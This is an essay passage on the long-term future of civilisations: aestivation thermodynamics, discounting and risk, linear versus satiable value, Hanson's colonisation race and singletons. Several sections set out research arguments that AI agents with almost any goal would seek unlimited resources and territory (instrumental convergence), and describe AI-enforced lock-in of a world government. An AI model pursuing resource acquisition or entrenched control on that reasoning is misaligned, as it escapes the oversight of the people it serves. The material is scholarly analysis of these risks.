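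A heat store 10 times hotter than the sky can power 6.7 C / (k ln 2) bit erasures, where C is the store's heat capacity and k is Boltzmann's constant. If a civilisation waits for the sky to cool by a factor of 100, the same store is then 1,000 times hotter than the sky and can power 992 C / (k ln 2) erasures, 148 times as many.

A civilisation has to wait for the whole period to get this result. If it spends what it can now, again when the sky is 10 times colder and again when it is 100 times colder, it gets 6.7 units each time, or about 20 in all. Spending more often yields less in total. When the sky cools by a small step ΔT, the store yields only about half of (ΔT/T)², so steps half as large each yield a quarter as much. A civilisation that spends continuously gets the first 6.7 units and almost nothing afterwards. When the sky is very cold, N is roughly proportional to 1/T, as Sandberg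 and colleagues claimed.

Bennett and colleagues think a civilisation could put off even this stage. It could enclose a region of empty space in insulating walls, so that the radiation inside became a new cold store under its control, and then run an engine between the old store and the new one. It would lose no later benefit because it would still have all the heat and entropy. They conclude that waiting helps only when two conditions hold. The civilisation must control all the matter it can reach, well enough to prevent wasteful flows of heat within that matter and into the sky. It must also have used up every difference inside that matter, leaving it all in equilibrium, and today's universe is far from that state.

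The enclosures would be very large, however. At 2.7 kelvin, a cubic metre of space contains only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules of background radiation. To absorb one joule without warming above 3.2 kelvin, a box would have to be 29 kilometres wide. Larger boxes need less wall per joule, but a sphere that absorbed the Sun's output for a year within the same temperature limit would be almost half a light year in radius. If its walls weighed 5 grams per square metre, like Garrett's panels, they would have about half the mass of the Sun. Using cold rock and gas as stores looks more practical than enclosing empty space.

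Using such stores still leaves most of the possible computing for later. After the two litres of water settle at 320 kelvin, an ideal engine releasing its waste heat to a sky at 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ kelvin could get another 4 × 10³⁴ erasures from them. The civilisation's early 7 × 10²⁴ erasures are about one five-billionth of the total. The reply therefore removes the reason to be inactive, but a civilisation that wanted as much computing as possible would still save nearly all its heat for a colder age, and it might be hard to see even while active.

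The reply also gives a civilisation a reason to expand early. As the universe cools, a lump of rock in equilibrium with its surroundings becomes a source of work if someone keeps its heat in until the sky is colder. Without that cooling, the rock would have no thermodynamic value. Insulating material can also help to enclose more radiation. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling sky is an additional incentive to take control of as much of the universe as possible, including the inert parts.

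Their remark that none of this is specific to computation applies even to living bodies. A person gives off 200 watts of heat at 300 kelvin. An ideal engine working into a 3-kelvin sky could turn 198 of those watts back into useful work, leaving a net energy use of 2 watts. If the sky cooled to 0.003 kelvin, net use would fall to 0.002 watts. The body's net energy use falls in proportion to the temperature of the sky, just as a computer's does. In practice, an engine that wasted 1 per cent of the heat would keep net use at 2 watts or more however cold the sky became, and someone would still have to turn the recovered work into food. A computer would need similarly low losses. At 10⁻⁵ kelvin, an avoidable loss of just 10⁻²⁸ joules per erasure would double its energy use. Software may be easier to run near these limits, but a living body could in principle benefit from a colder sky too.

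Sandberg and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer. Later papers on extraterrestrial civilisations mention the dispute without settling it. Garrett cites both sides and adds that a dormant civilisation would still give off some heat, because it needs machines to monitor, maintain and compute while it waits. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* notes that critics have attacked aestivation on thermodynamic grounds and for what the sleepers give up by not acting sooner.

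Bennett and colleagues seem right on the main point, that the aestivation paper greatly overstates the resources needed to erase information now. It is less certain how much waiting would help at the later stage. Bennett and colleagues note that their model leaves out factors including the finite amount of background radiation within reach, the limits of insulation and the growing difficulty of exchanging heat with an emptier sky. They say it is unclear whether any incentive to wait would remain in a more realistic model.

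### Patience and the risk of loss

Even if waiting multiplies what a store of resources can do, a civilisation might prefer to use its resources early because it discounts the future, giving later benefits less weight. Sandberg and colleagues give several reasons why an advanced civilisation would discount very little. It would have removed most threats to its survival. It would also have seen most of what the present universe offers, and machines could go on exploring while everyone slept. Travelling between galaxies and building on an astronomical scale take so long that only patient civilisations would attempt them, so the largest civilisations would tend to be patient. They also cite the philosopher John Broome's argument that it may make sense to discount the prices of commodities but not well-being itself.

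Their most distinctive reason is that a software mind could pause itself and experience a wait of any length as an instant. If people dislike waiting because of how it feels, a paused mind would have nothing to dislike. A person who discounted the future by 1 per cent per calendar year would reject a 400,000-fold gain that took more than about 1,300 years to arrive. If she applied the same rate only to the time she experienced, she would accept the gain however long she was paused.

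Pausing does not protect a civilisation's stored energy from being lost. By Sandberg and colleagues' figures, the number of bit erasures a joule can power doubles about every 10 billion years. Waiting increases the expected number of erasures only if the chance of still having the store takes longer than that to halve, which means the annual risk of losing everything must be below about 1 in 14 billion. That risk includes war, theft, accident and a change of mind by whoever decides when computing resumes.

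The argument from selection does not support a figure that low. A civilisation that spends 163 million years spreading to the edge of its supercluster has shown it can plan on that scale, but the wait for the universe to cool to 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ kelvin is about a thousand times longer. Expansion also rewards whoever arrives first, which could favour civilisations in a hurry.

Keeping copies reduces the risk. Sandberg and colleagues cite a result that, ignoring the decay of matter, a system has some chance of lasting for ever if its number of backups grows as the logarithm of time. This partly answers Krauss and Starkman's worry about the alarm clock, since many clocks can check and replace one another. But some machines then have to keep running to replace and guard the copies, and someone has to trust those machines. Backups also give little protection against a fault or an enemy that affects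 them all at once.

Early computing may have uses that later computing cannot replace. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *In physical eschatology is aestivation a sound strategy* argues that a civilisation may need some results soon to control what happens later. Another replies that the computing resources of one star system are already huge and might be enough for this. If so, the civilisation could plan with a tiny part of its supply and save the rest. Hanson adds that a civilisation running slowly to save negentropy has a reason to start soon, because slow calculations take a long time to finish.

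Human states are far from meeting the condition on risk. Sandberg told the 80,000 Hours podcast that civilisations seem to have a kind of half-life, with a risk of collapse that does not appear to rise with age. A constant risk reduces the expected value of a distant benefit just as a constant discount rate does. If a state's half-life were 1,000 years, its chance of lasting even 100,000 years would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. A software society with the same institutions would face the same odds, so low risk depends more on how well a society governs and protects itself than on what its members are made of.

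Mortality is another obstacle to waiting. A wait of 180 billion years is more than 2 billion human lifetimes of 80 years. Each generation would have to save the store for people it would never meet, and any generation could decide to spend it. In a paused software society, the individuals who agreed to wait could be the ones who later benefited. Sandberg and colleagues accept that short-lived members may discount the future heavily even when their civilisation has good reason not to. If Broome's argument is sound, a human state has as much reason to be patient as a software one, but its citizens would be waiting for the benefit of others.

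Supplying energy to those generations would be the easy part. At humanity's present rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, 180 billion years of energy use equals the Sun's output over three and a half days. A biological polity could keep a large population awake while using almost none of its stored energy.

A biological civilisation might also learn to suspend and revive living people, so its citizens could sleep through the wait too. They would be harder to protect than suspended software, because caretakers can keep many copies of a program in different places and use them to repair one another, while a frozen body has to stay intact.

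## Whether the demand for computation can be satisfied

A civilisation gains by waiting for a colder universe, catching more starlight or settling more galaxies only if it has a use for the extra computing. The argument's third premise is that software minds will always have such a use, because their demand for resources is never satisfied.

### Linear and satiable value

An agent has linear value if each extra unit of resources is worth as much to it as the one before, and satiable value if extra resources soon add little or nothing. Suppose an agent owns one star system and must choose between a sure 1 per cent of a galaxy of 100 billion stars and a 2 per cent chance of the whole galaxy.

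If its value is linear, it takes the gamble, which brings in 2 billion stars on average against a sure 1 billion. Now suppose its value is logarithmic above its starting endowment:

V = ln(1 + n),

where n is the number of stars it gains. The sure billion is worth 20.7. The whole galaxy is worth only 25.3, so a 2 per cent chance of it is worth about 0.5. This agent takes the sure option, and it would refuse the gamble unless the chance of winning were at least 82 per cent.

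Logarithmic value has no upper limit, so this agent would always take another star if doing so required no sacrifice. But after the first billion stars, the next is worth roughly a billionth as much as the first. Other agents, such as a society that wants only 10 billion comfortable lives, might stop wanting more.

The same difference affects whether a civilisation should wait for the universe to cool. A civilisation with a billion stars' worth of fuel might be able to get 400,000 times as much computing from it by waiting, but be left with only its home star if it lost the fuel. If it values computing linearly, it should wait as long as its chance of keeping the fuel is above 1 in 400,000, but if it values computing logarithmically, that chance must be above 62 per cent.

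### Why software minds might never have enough

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, observes that extra wealth does less and less for people today once they have met their basic needs, and that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, add that humans can live only so long, feel only so much joy and have only so many children, and argue that digital minds could escape all these limits.

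Copying is the simplest way for a software population to use more resources. Raising a human adult takes about two decades, but a software society can add a trained adult as soon as it has the hardware. If a population that began with one mind doubled every year by copying, it would exceed 8 billion after 33 years. If copying drove wages down to the cost of hardware, as in Shulman's account of emulations, most minds would be poor no matter how much the civilisation owned. Shulman and Bostrom say the minds' claims on any welfare fund would then be "effectively insatiable".

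Biological populations can also outgrow any supply, though more slowly. Bostrom cautiously estimates that an average star could support 10¹⁰ humans, which gives 10²³ in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. A population of ten billion growing by 1 per cent a year would reach that total in about 3,000 years, long before its ships could cross the supercluster.

So far, richer humans have tended to have fewer children. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that families are much smaller than they were two hundred years ago. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people. Being able to have more children evidently does not mean that people want them. Software minds might show the same restraint, but the few that did not could soon outnumber the rest. One participant in the discussion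 under *Superintelligence 18*, a guide from the reading group on Bostrom's book, raises the case of minds that like to reproduce fast and find a way to make that desire permanent in their descendants. Software minds could presumably do this by copying the desire exactly.

Minds that already exist could use more computing by running faster. Shulman and Bostrom think humanlike digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would experience 100,000 years in a century. Until the machines approached their physical limits, doubling the speed would take about twice the hardware, so each extra unit of hardware would add about as much experience as the one before.

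This matters to anyone who thinks there is reason to benefit existing people but none to create new ones. On that view, room for more copies has no value in itself, but extra years for existing people may be worth a great deal. Whether the hundred-thousandth year would be as good as the first depends on the mind. Human pleasures fade through boredom and habituation, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that designers could weaken both in a digital mind. If they did, the value of its life would grow linearly with lifespan because of how it was designed, not simply because it is software.

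### Efficiency is not appetite

Much of Shulman and Bostrom's case concerns how much good a digital mind can get from a given amount of resources. In one example, the energy that supports one human for a month supports ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life per joule. This efficiency doesn't show that demand never ends. A society that wants a fixed number of good years could get them with 1/120 of the energy, while one that wants as many as possible would value each joule 120 times as highly and be keener to expand.

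*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* makes a related complaint. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual better than any human at turning resources into its own well-being, but their first reason for expecting such beings is that digital minds will be numerous. A trillion minds can together have an enormous claim on resources even if each is easy to satisfy.

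Present hardware is far from this efficiency. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, estimates that AI hardware performs about 10¹² operations per joule in real use and that a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁶ operations a second. At those rates, hardware would need 10 kilowatts to match a brain's processing rate, 500 times the 20 watts the brain uses. Sharma warns that the figure for the brain could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and that matching its processing rate would not by itself reproduce a mind.

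Software minds could also be far easier to satisfy than people. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a designer could give a mind the sole preference that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone presses a particular red button at least once. Some philosophers would not count such preferences towards a mind's well-being, but these preferences could still determine what the mind does with a galaxy.

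A civilisation could also use unlimited computing to work on harder problems. Some, such as calculating more digits of pi, never end. But for many problems, the value of extra computing falls off quickly. In a search through every possible combination of yes-or-no choices, each additional choice doubles the work, so a civilisation with 400,000 times as much computing could add only 18 choices to the largest search it could finish. The full 10³⁰-fold gain from the coldest possible universe would add only 99. If a civilisation values the size of the searches it can complete, its demand for computing has no end, but the value it gets grows only logarithmically with the amount of computing.

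### Lives per star

Linear value leads to some of the largest numbers in this literature. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates how many lives the Virgo Supercluster could support and counts each century of delay in settling it as a loss. He assumes 10¹³ stars, each powering a computer that performs 10⁴² operations a second, and up to 10¹⁷ operations a second for each human mind. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. The total for biological humans is 10²³, smaller by a factor of 10¹⁵.

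The argument does not depend on minds running as software, because the estimate for biological people is already vast. It does require that a person's welfare counts no less when many others are also happy, and that later welfare counts as much as earlier welfare. Bostrom says both conditions can be relaxed somewhat. For instance, part of what is good might be diversity, which grows more slowly than population, as long as another significant part keeps increasing as more happy people are added.

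A civilisation that values resources linearly doesn't necessarily have reason to hurry either. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. Bostrom calculates that reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Such a civilisation might therefore spend a long time making itself safe before it expanded.

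### Growing inward and growing outward

*Hutter on Singularity*, a post by Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, quotes the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on two ways a software society could grow. In an inward explosion, the society turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers until the matter becomes computronium. Life inside speeds up until outsiders can no longer follow it, but the outsiders keep their land. In an outward explosion, the society turns more and more matter into computers of fixed efficiency. Outsiders then have to compete with it for resources or flee, and eventually they have nowhere to go.

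The two can also happen in sequence. An inward explosion has to end when it reaches the physical limits of computing. From Sharma's figure of 10¹² operations per joule, efficiency could double at most 28 times before reaching the Landauer limit at room temperature, even if each operation erased only one bit. Colder sites and reversible computing could allow more doublings, but not indefinitely. A civilisation that still wanted more computing would then need more matter.

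Expanding through space is much slower than copying minds. If a civilisation spreads in all directions at nearly the speed of light through evenly scattered stars, its territory grows with the cube of time. A million years after setting out, it needs another 260,000 years to double its territory. A population that could double every year would have to almost stop growing, or its members would become poorer.

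*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* summarises the futurist John Smart's transcension hypothesis as the idea that civilisations move towards dense, efficient computing instead of colonising outwards. This would make sense for a civilisation that mainly valued fast, shared thought, since messages from a computer thousands of light years away would take thousands of years to arrive. It makes less sense for one that wants as many happy lives as possible, because those lives are just as good far away.

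The same paper discusses Sergey Popov, who argues that if prestige and romance are the main reasons to colonise a galaxy, a civilisation that let rational machines help decide might not bother. The paper replies that expansion can also serve as insurance and scientific observation, and that it need not take much energy. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light has 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, about what humanity uses in two seconds. Building the probe and slowing it down would take additional energy. One launch a year for 10,000 years could reach every star system within 100 light years. A civilisation could therefore spread widely while leaving nearly all the matter it passed untouched, so a wide territory would not prove a high demand for resources.

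Hanson doubts that faster growth always means taking more land. Farmers displaced foragers from nearly all the land they could farm, but industry has taken over much less land, and farming has continued around it. If a software economy depended little on land, he sees no reason for it to displace older ways of life quickly. The comparison seems reasonable for the early stages, but it is less reassuring about the long run, when a dense computing economy might need all the sunlight that falls on the farms.

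### Nearly any goal rewards more resources

A biological polity might want unlimited resources for the same reasons as a software one. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro has argued since *The basic AI drives* (2008) that agents with very different goals will try to acquire resources and use them efficiently. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he imagines a robot that cares only about winning chess games. It could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, and more computers would let it search further ahead. It would also have a reason to look for resources in space and reach them before anyone else could take them. According to an article on his website, Self-Aware Systems, the argument applies equally to "rational animals, humans, corporations, and political groups with simple goals".

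Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that some intermediate aims are useful for so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He calls this instrumental convergence. He accepts that much human accumulation of resources is about status, and that a singleton would have no rivals to impress. It could still use extra resources to create more lives, run for longer, make backups or strengthen its defences.

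Bostrom extends the argument to agents with very limited goals. A superintelligence that cares only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build computers that work out how to run the planet better, or to build stronger defences around it. Once it had a probe that could copy itself, taking more territory would require almost no further effort, so even a tiny benefit would justify it. Discounting the future would not change this. The benefit of a probe launched in 100 million years would be very small from today's standpoint, but the discount would shrink the value of the resources used to launch it by the same factor.

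In his most extreme example, an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check its count again and again. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would continue as long as it had no better use for the resources.

That last condition matters a great deal. If each check halves the remaining chance of error, forty checks reduce it to less than a trillionth of what it was. An agent that put even a trillionth of its total value on leaving the rest of the galaxy alone would therefore stop after about forty. Omohundro's article describes how designers could create this safeguard deliberately, by building a machine to place a low value on resources outside a fixed initial pool. Bostrom also allows exceptions for agents that lack cheap technology or face equally powerful rivals.

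Omohundro's phrase "with simple goals" suggests that human states, which have many goals at once, might behave differently. But a mixture of goals can still produce unlimited demand. Omohundro's resource balance principle says that an agent should divide its resources so that the last unit adds the same value wherever it goes. Suppose a state puts x units into the comfort of its citizens and y units into creating new lives, and its total value is

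100 ln x + y.

If the state has already spent x units on comfort, an extra unit of comfort is worth 100/x, while an extra unit of new lives is always worth 1. The state should therefore spend 100 units on comfort and everything else on new lives. Comfort gets 10 per cent of the total if the state has 1,000 units, but only 0.01 per cent if it has a million. One linear goal among many is enough to make the state want more resources without limit, even if that goal looks minor while the state is poor.

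Shulman and Bostrom use the same difference in appetite to propose a compromise. If digital super-beneficiaries got 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans got 0.01 per cent, someone who wanted the greatest total welfare would lose almost nothing. They think humans might also value this outcome at least 90 per cent as much as having everything, since their share would still make them astronomically rich. This estimate assumes that human wants level off quickly. The logarithmic agent at the start of this section would value 0.01 per cent of a galaxy only 64 per cent as much as the whole galaxy.

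Some goals give a civilisation reasons to leave matter alone. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, part of the 2025 series Better Futures, mentions environmentalist views on which the best outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as an eternal nature reserve. People or software could hold such a view and might still want to control the reserve, if only to keep others out.

### When diminishing value behaves like linear value

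In the same essay, Forethought examines how the value of a future depends on the resources available. If value is linear in resources, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve just one 20-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Linear value would also make a 1 in 100,000 chance of a near-perfect universe, with extinction otherwise, better than the certainty of a wonderful society confined to the solar system. Many people reject linear value because it favours such extreme gambles, and suppose instead that value levels off.

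The essay argues that this often makes little practical difference. Suppose an agent values the universe at the logarithm of the number of galaxies in good use anywhere. If other civilisations already have a trillion galaxies in good use, adding 10 billion more raises the value by 0.00995 and adding 20 billion raises it by 0.0198. Doubling the number added almost exactly doubles the gain, because a logarithm is nearly linear over changes that are small relative to the total. This agent would therefore choose a 2 per cent chance of a whole galaxy over a certain 1 per cent of it.

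In practice, value levels off only for an agent that counts its own contribution separately and puts a fairly low ceiling on its value. Forethought finds such views implausible, partly because someone who holds one can prefer an option that gives the universe as a whole worse odds. That may be right as a claim about ethics, but the essay is about which futures are best, and a civilisation need not want what is best. Human states spend far more on their own citizens than on equally needy foreigners, so concern for the universe as a whole poorly predicts their behaviour.

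A civilisation whose interest in good things levelled off might still want territory to prevent bad things. Forethought considers a view that adds up good and bad things separately, and on which happy lives in one solar system are worth at least half of the highest possible value. If bad things count in the same way, one star system's worth of suffering outweighs half of all possible good, even in a universe otherwise full of happy lives. A civilisation that held this view could meet its need for good lives at home, but it would have a strong reason to police every other system it could reach, and that would also take resources.

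### What people already do with computers

Human demand for computing is growing quickly. Sharma, citing the International Energy Agency, puts data centres' electricity use at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and a projected 945 by 2030, which is growth of about 15 per cent a year. In March 2026, SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced Terafab, a chip factory in Texas. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, the factory is meant to produce enough AI hardware each year to draw a terawatt of power, about 21 times the average power use of all data centres in 2024. The paper notes that this is a commercial ambition, not an engineering result.

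Long extrapolations of such growth are unreliable. At 15 per cent a year, data centres would take about 44 years to reach the amount of energy humanity now uses for everything, and under 270 years to reach the Sun's total output. They now use about 0.24 per cent of humanity's energy. Sharma calculates that if all of humanity's energy went to AI hardware, the total computing would be between 1,800 and 11,000 times what the world had available for AI in 2024. Other uses of energy, the price of chips and the limits of current software hold demand down for now.

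These figures describe a biological society. Its members eat roughly as much as people always have, but that has not limited how much computing they use. They want computing for entertainment, work and competition. This supports the idea that demand for computing is hard to satisfy, but weakens the claim that only a civilisation made of software would have such a demand.

### Four civilisations

The table separates what a civilisation is made of from what it wants. It uses the figures in *Astronomical Waste* for the number of lives a star can support.

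| | Linear goals | Satiable goals |
|---|---|---|
| Biological polity | Wants as many human lives as possible. Each star supports about 10¹⁰, so it settles every star it can reach. | Wants 10 billion comfortable lives. One star is enough, apart from insurance and fuel for later. |
| Computing civilisation | Wants as many software lives as possible. Each star supports about 10²⁵, so it also uses every star it can reach. | Wants 10 billion software lives at a fixed speed. It needs about 10⁻¹⁵ of what one star can support. |

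How much territory a civilisation wants depends far more on its goals than on what it is made of. Both linear civilisations expand without limit, although they build different things. The biological one might not stay biological. If it values good lives and doesn't care whether they have bodies, it should build computers, which could support 10¹⁵ times as many lives around each star. It has a reason to keep settling humans only if it values bodies for their own sake.

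How much energy a satiable civilisation needs depends largely on how long it wants to last. A population of fixed size uses energy at a steady rate, so its total demand grows with time. Powering present-day humanity for 10³⁴ years, one estimate of how long protons last, would take the energy from fusing about 5 billion Suns' mass of hydrogen. A society that wanted only to continue as it was for that long would need a sizeable part of a galaxy. Software minds could make the same fuel last much longer by running slowly in the cold, so in this case being made of software would reduce demand.

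Being made of software could still affect which goals a civilisation ends up with. Bostrom shares Yudkowsky's later view that great intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a civilisation of intelligent machines might want endless digits of pi or almost nothing. He also thinks a machine with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. Simple goals include some that never run out, like calculating digits of pi, and some that can be satisfied, like the red button.

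Hutter gives a better reason to expect high demand for resources. Software societies might begin with many different goals, but minds that want more resources will tend to get them and make more copies of themselves, while the others die out. Eventually most of the population would want to compete for resources, whatever its designers had intended. Natural selection has the same effect on living things, but more slowly, because it works through generations and imperfect inheritance. Selection among exact copies could finish within decades, unless some authority limited copying before the minds that want less became a small minority.

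## Competition for resources and control by a single authority

A civilisation that wants to save its fuel, or to stop its population from outgrowing its supplies, has to restrain members who would rather do otherwise. The argument's fourth premise is that a single authority could do this. This premise has less to do with computers than the others do, since human states also tax, ration and forbid. Asking what each kind of civilisation would do with nobody in charge helps show whether the premise distinguishes a computing civilisation from a biological one.

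### A race that rewards spending

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlers who spread from star to star without a common government. A ship lands in an empty star system and founds a colony, which grows for a while and then launches its own ships. Nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so whoever reaches one first keeps it. In the model, technology has stopped improving, and the settlers vary in what they want and are free to act on it. The process has run long enough for selection to determine who is at the frontier.

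Suppose a colony grows for s years, and its ships then fly x light years at speed v. The frontier advances at

w = x / (s + x/v).

If a colony launches N ships and one in A survives the flight, it has N/A successors on average. A lineage with N/A above 1 can make longer flights or shorter stays without dying out, and doing so moves it ahead of the others. But longer flights destroy more ships, and shorter stays leave less time to build them, so N/A falls. The frontier speeds up until N/A is 1. At that point each colony puts everything it can into ships, and on average only one ship founds a new colony.

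A colony that saves part of its resources cannot keep up with colonies that spend everything on expansion. Suppose a colony can build 1,000 ships after 100 years of growth, the ships travel at almost the speed of light, and one in 1,000 survives a flight of 100 light years. The frontier then moves at half the speed of light. A colony that saves half its resources launches 500 ships. If the danger per light year is constant, its lineage has to shorten its flights to 90 light years to survive, which slows its advance by about 5 per cent. When the spenders have gone 10,000 light years, the savers are 530 light years behind, among systems that already have owners.

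The spenders gain little for the resources they use. Without rivals, the savers would have filled 85 per cent as much space as the spenders in the same time and kept half of the resources they found.

Hanson's racers plan for the long term. They delay launching until growth at home slows, and they will hold any investment indefinitely as long as its returns keep pace with the frontier. However, they have no use for wealth that stays behind, so hydrogen stored until the universe is colder would be worth almost nothing to them.

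Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks, because racing colonists skip any resource that takes too long to exploit. He suggests that these skipped resources may include most of a star's light and mass. A patient civilisation could therefore still find most of the matter it wanted after the race. But nothing in the model protects what is left, and Hanson allows that slower waves of settlers might follow and take it.

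Selection also needs many generations. The frontier in the example passes through 100 generations in 10,000 light years. *Space races* points out that settlement by very long flights involves few generations and uses limited resources, so competition might lead to different strategies. If one star system launched probes directly to distant galaxies, the senders' values could matter more than selection along the way.

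Hanson's equations don't depend on what the settlers are made of. Software would probably need smaller ships than living crews, which would make the race faster. It could also copy its values exactly, which would leave less variation for selection to act on, but a single lineage that preferred racing would be enough to start a race. Rival software civilisations are not obviously better than rival biological ones at avoiding the race.

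### Stopping the race

Bostrom lists preventing such a race among the main advantages of a singleton. The authority could assign every star system to an owner before anyone set out, and take away any system that someone else seized. Settlers would then gain nothing by arriving early, so they could use fewer resources on travel and save the rest.

Control by a single authority would have to start early. In an email discussion in March 1998, Wei Dai suggested that colonists could police others in the same area. Hanson replied that enforceable property rights would slow settlement, so rule-breakers could slip ahead, and that the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. In the example above, the settlers already move at the fastest sustainable speed, so pursuers can gain on them only by making flights so long that each generation of pursuers is smaller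 than the last. For one colony of pursuers to make up 100 light years, about a million would have to begin the chase, and making up 200 light years would take a trillion.

Hanson called the rule-breakers "sooners", after the settlers who sneaked into Oklahoma before the 1889 land run officially began. The United States could cancel the settlers' claims because it already governed the territory. An authority in space would need its officials and rules on board the first ships. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends delaying widespread settlement and restricting claims on resources beyond the Earth. It warns that a country or company with a billion times the energy the Earth gets from sunlight could dominate the others without fighting them.

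Rivals would find it harder to save resources than a single authority would, even if all of them were patient. Suppose two civilisations each have a store of fuel that will power 400,000 times as much computing if they wait. Neither wants to burn its own store, but either could double its holdings by seizing the other's. Each then has to use some of its resources for defence, and may be tempted to strike first.

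Agreements between rivals can still work in some conditions. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, states with conflicting claims have left a continent almost unexploited, although they had little to gain from exploiting it. Wei Dai suggested that competing regions of space would race only at their borders and might leave their interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long. Rivals might therefore save resources too, but a singleton could do so without using as many for defence.

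### What competition does to minds

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom worries that competition could remove what makes a civilisation worth having. Besides the economy of mindless modules described earlier, he considers a world of complete minds that only work. People spend a lot of time on music, jokes, sport and conversation, and some of these activities may have evolved because they display health or intelligence to others. Software minds might be able to prove their abilities by letting others inspect their code, which would make these displays a waste of computing time.

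A small difference in how much groups reinvest can eventually leave one of them with almost all the wealth. Suppose two groups of minds begin with equal wealth and earn 10 per cent a year on it. One group reinvests everything, while the other spends a tenth of its income on things it enjoys, so its wealth grows by 9 per cent a year. After 500 years, the second group owns about 1 per cent of the total.

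A singleton could prevent this by changing what competition rewards. In the example, a 10 per cent tax on the income of the minds that only work would make the two groups grow equally fast. The tax would have to apply everywhere, because an untaxed region would outgrow the rest. The authority would also have to judge correctly which activities are worth protecting. Human societies address a similar problem with laws limiting working hours, but the problem is more urgent among software minds because selection works faster there.

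### Guarding fuel during a long sleep

A dormant civilisation has to protect its store of resources from its own members, newcomers and equals. Sandberg and colleagues imagine autonomous machines that stay active to do this, including by stopping any part of the civilisation from becoming active early.

New intelligent species might also evolve inside the territory. The guards could ban them from launching self-replicating probes, since a few of these can settle a large region. The guards might also limit the newcomers' technology permanently, or admit them to the civilisation later. Preventing intelligent life from evolving would be simpler, but no such policy can have succeeded here, because humans exist.

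Attacking a newcomer also takes resources. In a simple model of warfare that Sandberg and colleagues use, the resources needed to conquer a spherical territory grow with the square of its radius, while the resources inside it grow with the cube. A very small civilisation may therefore take more resources to conquer than it holds, and the guards might do best to ignore it until it began to spread.

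An equally advanced civilisation is harder to deal with. Both sides would have expanded at about the same speed, close to the physical limit, and each could draw only on regions its messages had reached, so they would meet with nearly equal resources. They could fight, settle on a border, or merge if their goals were compatible. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a defender could make conquest pointless by threatening to destroy whatever the invader was about to capture. Machines with fixed orders could make this threat believable, though they might also carry it out after a false alarm. The threat would not deter an invader that wanted the resources destroyed. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a civilisation devoted to reducing suffering that meets one planning to create a large amount of it.

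A biological polity could build the same guards. The plan requires agreement on the guards' orders and enough control to stop anyone from changing them.

### When the authority is wrong

A singleton's bad choices affect everyone. If 1,000 independent regions each have a 10 per cent chance of ruining their resources through a bad policy, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will almost certainly lose about a tenth of the total. A singleton with the same chance of error will probably lose nothing, but it has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. The expected loss is equal, so a civilisation with linear value would be indifferent. One with satiable value should prefer the independent regions, since nine tenths of the resources would be nearly as good as all of them.

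Independent states also help to correct one another, but a singleton has no outsiders to learn from or to rescue its people. Bostrom notes that a badly run state may lose ground to competitors, that its people can leave, and that outsiders may intervene or offer a better example. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. It also gives the example of Japan, which had nearly given up guns but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

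Its mistakes might also last. Finnveden and his co-authors consider how artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would affect the lifespan of institutions. They call a feature of the future locked in once uncertainty about how it will turn out has fallen sharply. Governments have fallen because foreigners invaded, leaders aged and died, new technology favoured new values, or their own supporters rebelled. A world government staffed by loyal AI systems would have no foreign enemies on Earth, its officials would neither die nor join a coup, and technology would eventually stop changing.

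Such an institution could also preserve its founders' aims in detail. Unlike a written constitution, a founder's stored mind could answer questions about problems the founders had never imagined. Redundant copies would protect the stored mind from damage. If each of three copies of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about three times in a trillion.

As with Shulman's emulations, learning threatens the founders' aims more than damage does, and restoring saved copies is again one remedy. The institution could brief the copies in different ways and let them vote on important decisions. If drift were still a concern, it could forbid the kinds of philosophical thought that cause it. The three authors think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens, but say they cannot rule out every source of drift.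 They argue that such stability is feasible and make no strong claim that anyone will pursue it.

A government would not need all this technology at the start. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a short period of entrenched power leads to a longer one. For example, the leaders of a world government might secure their position for a few decades and use that time to secure it for centuries.

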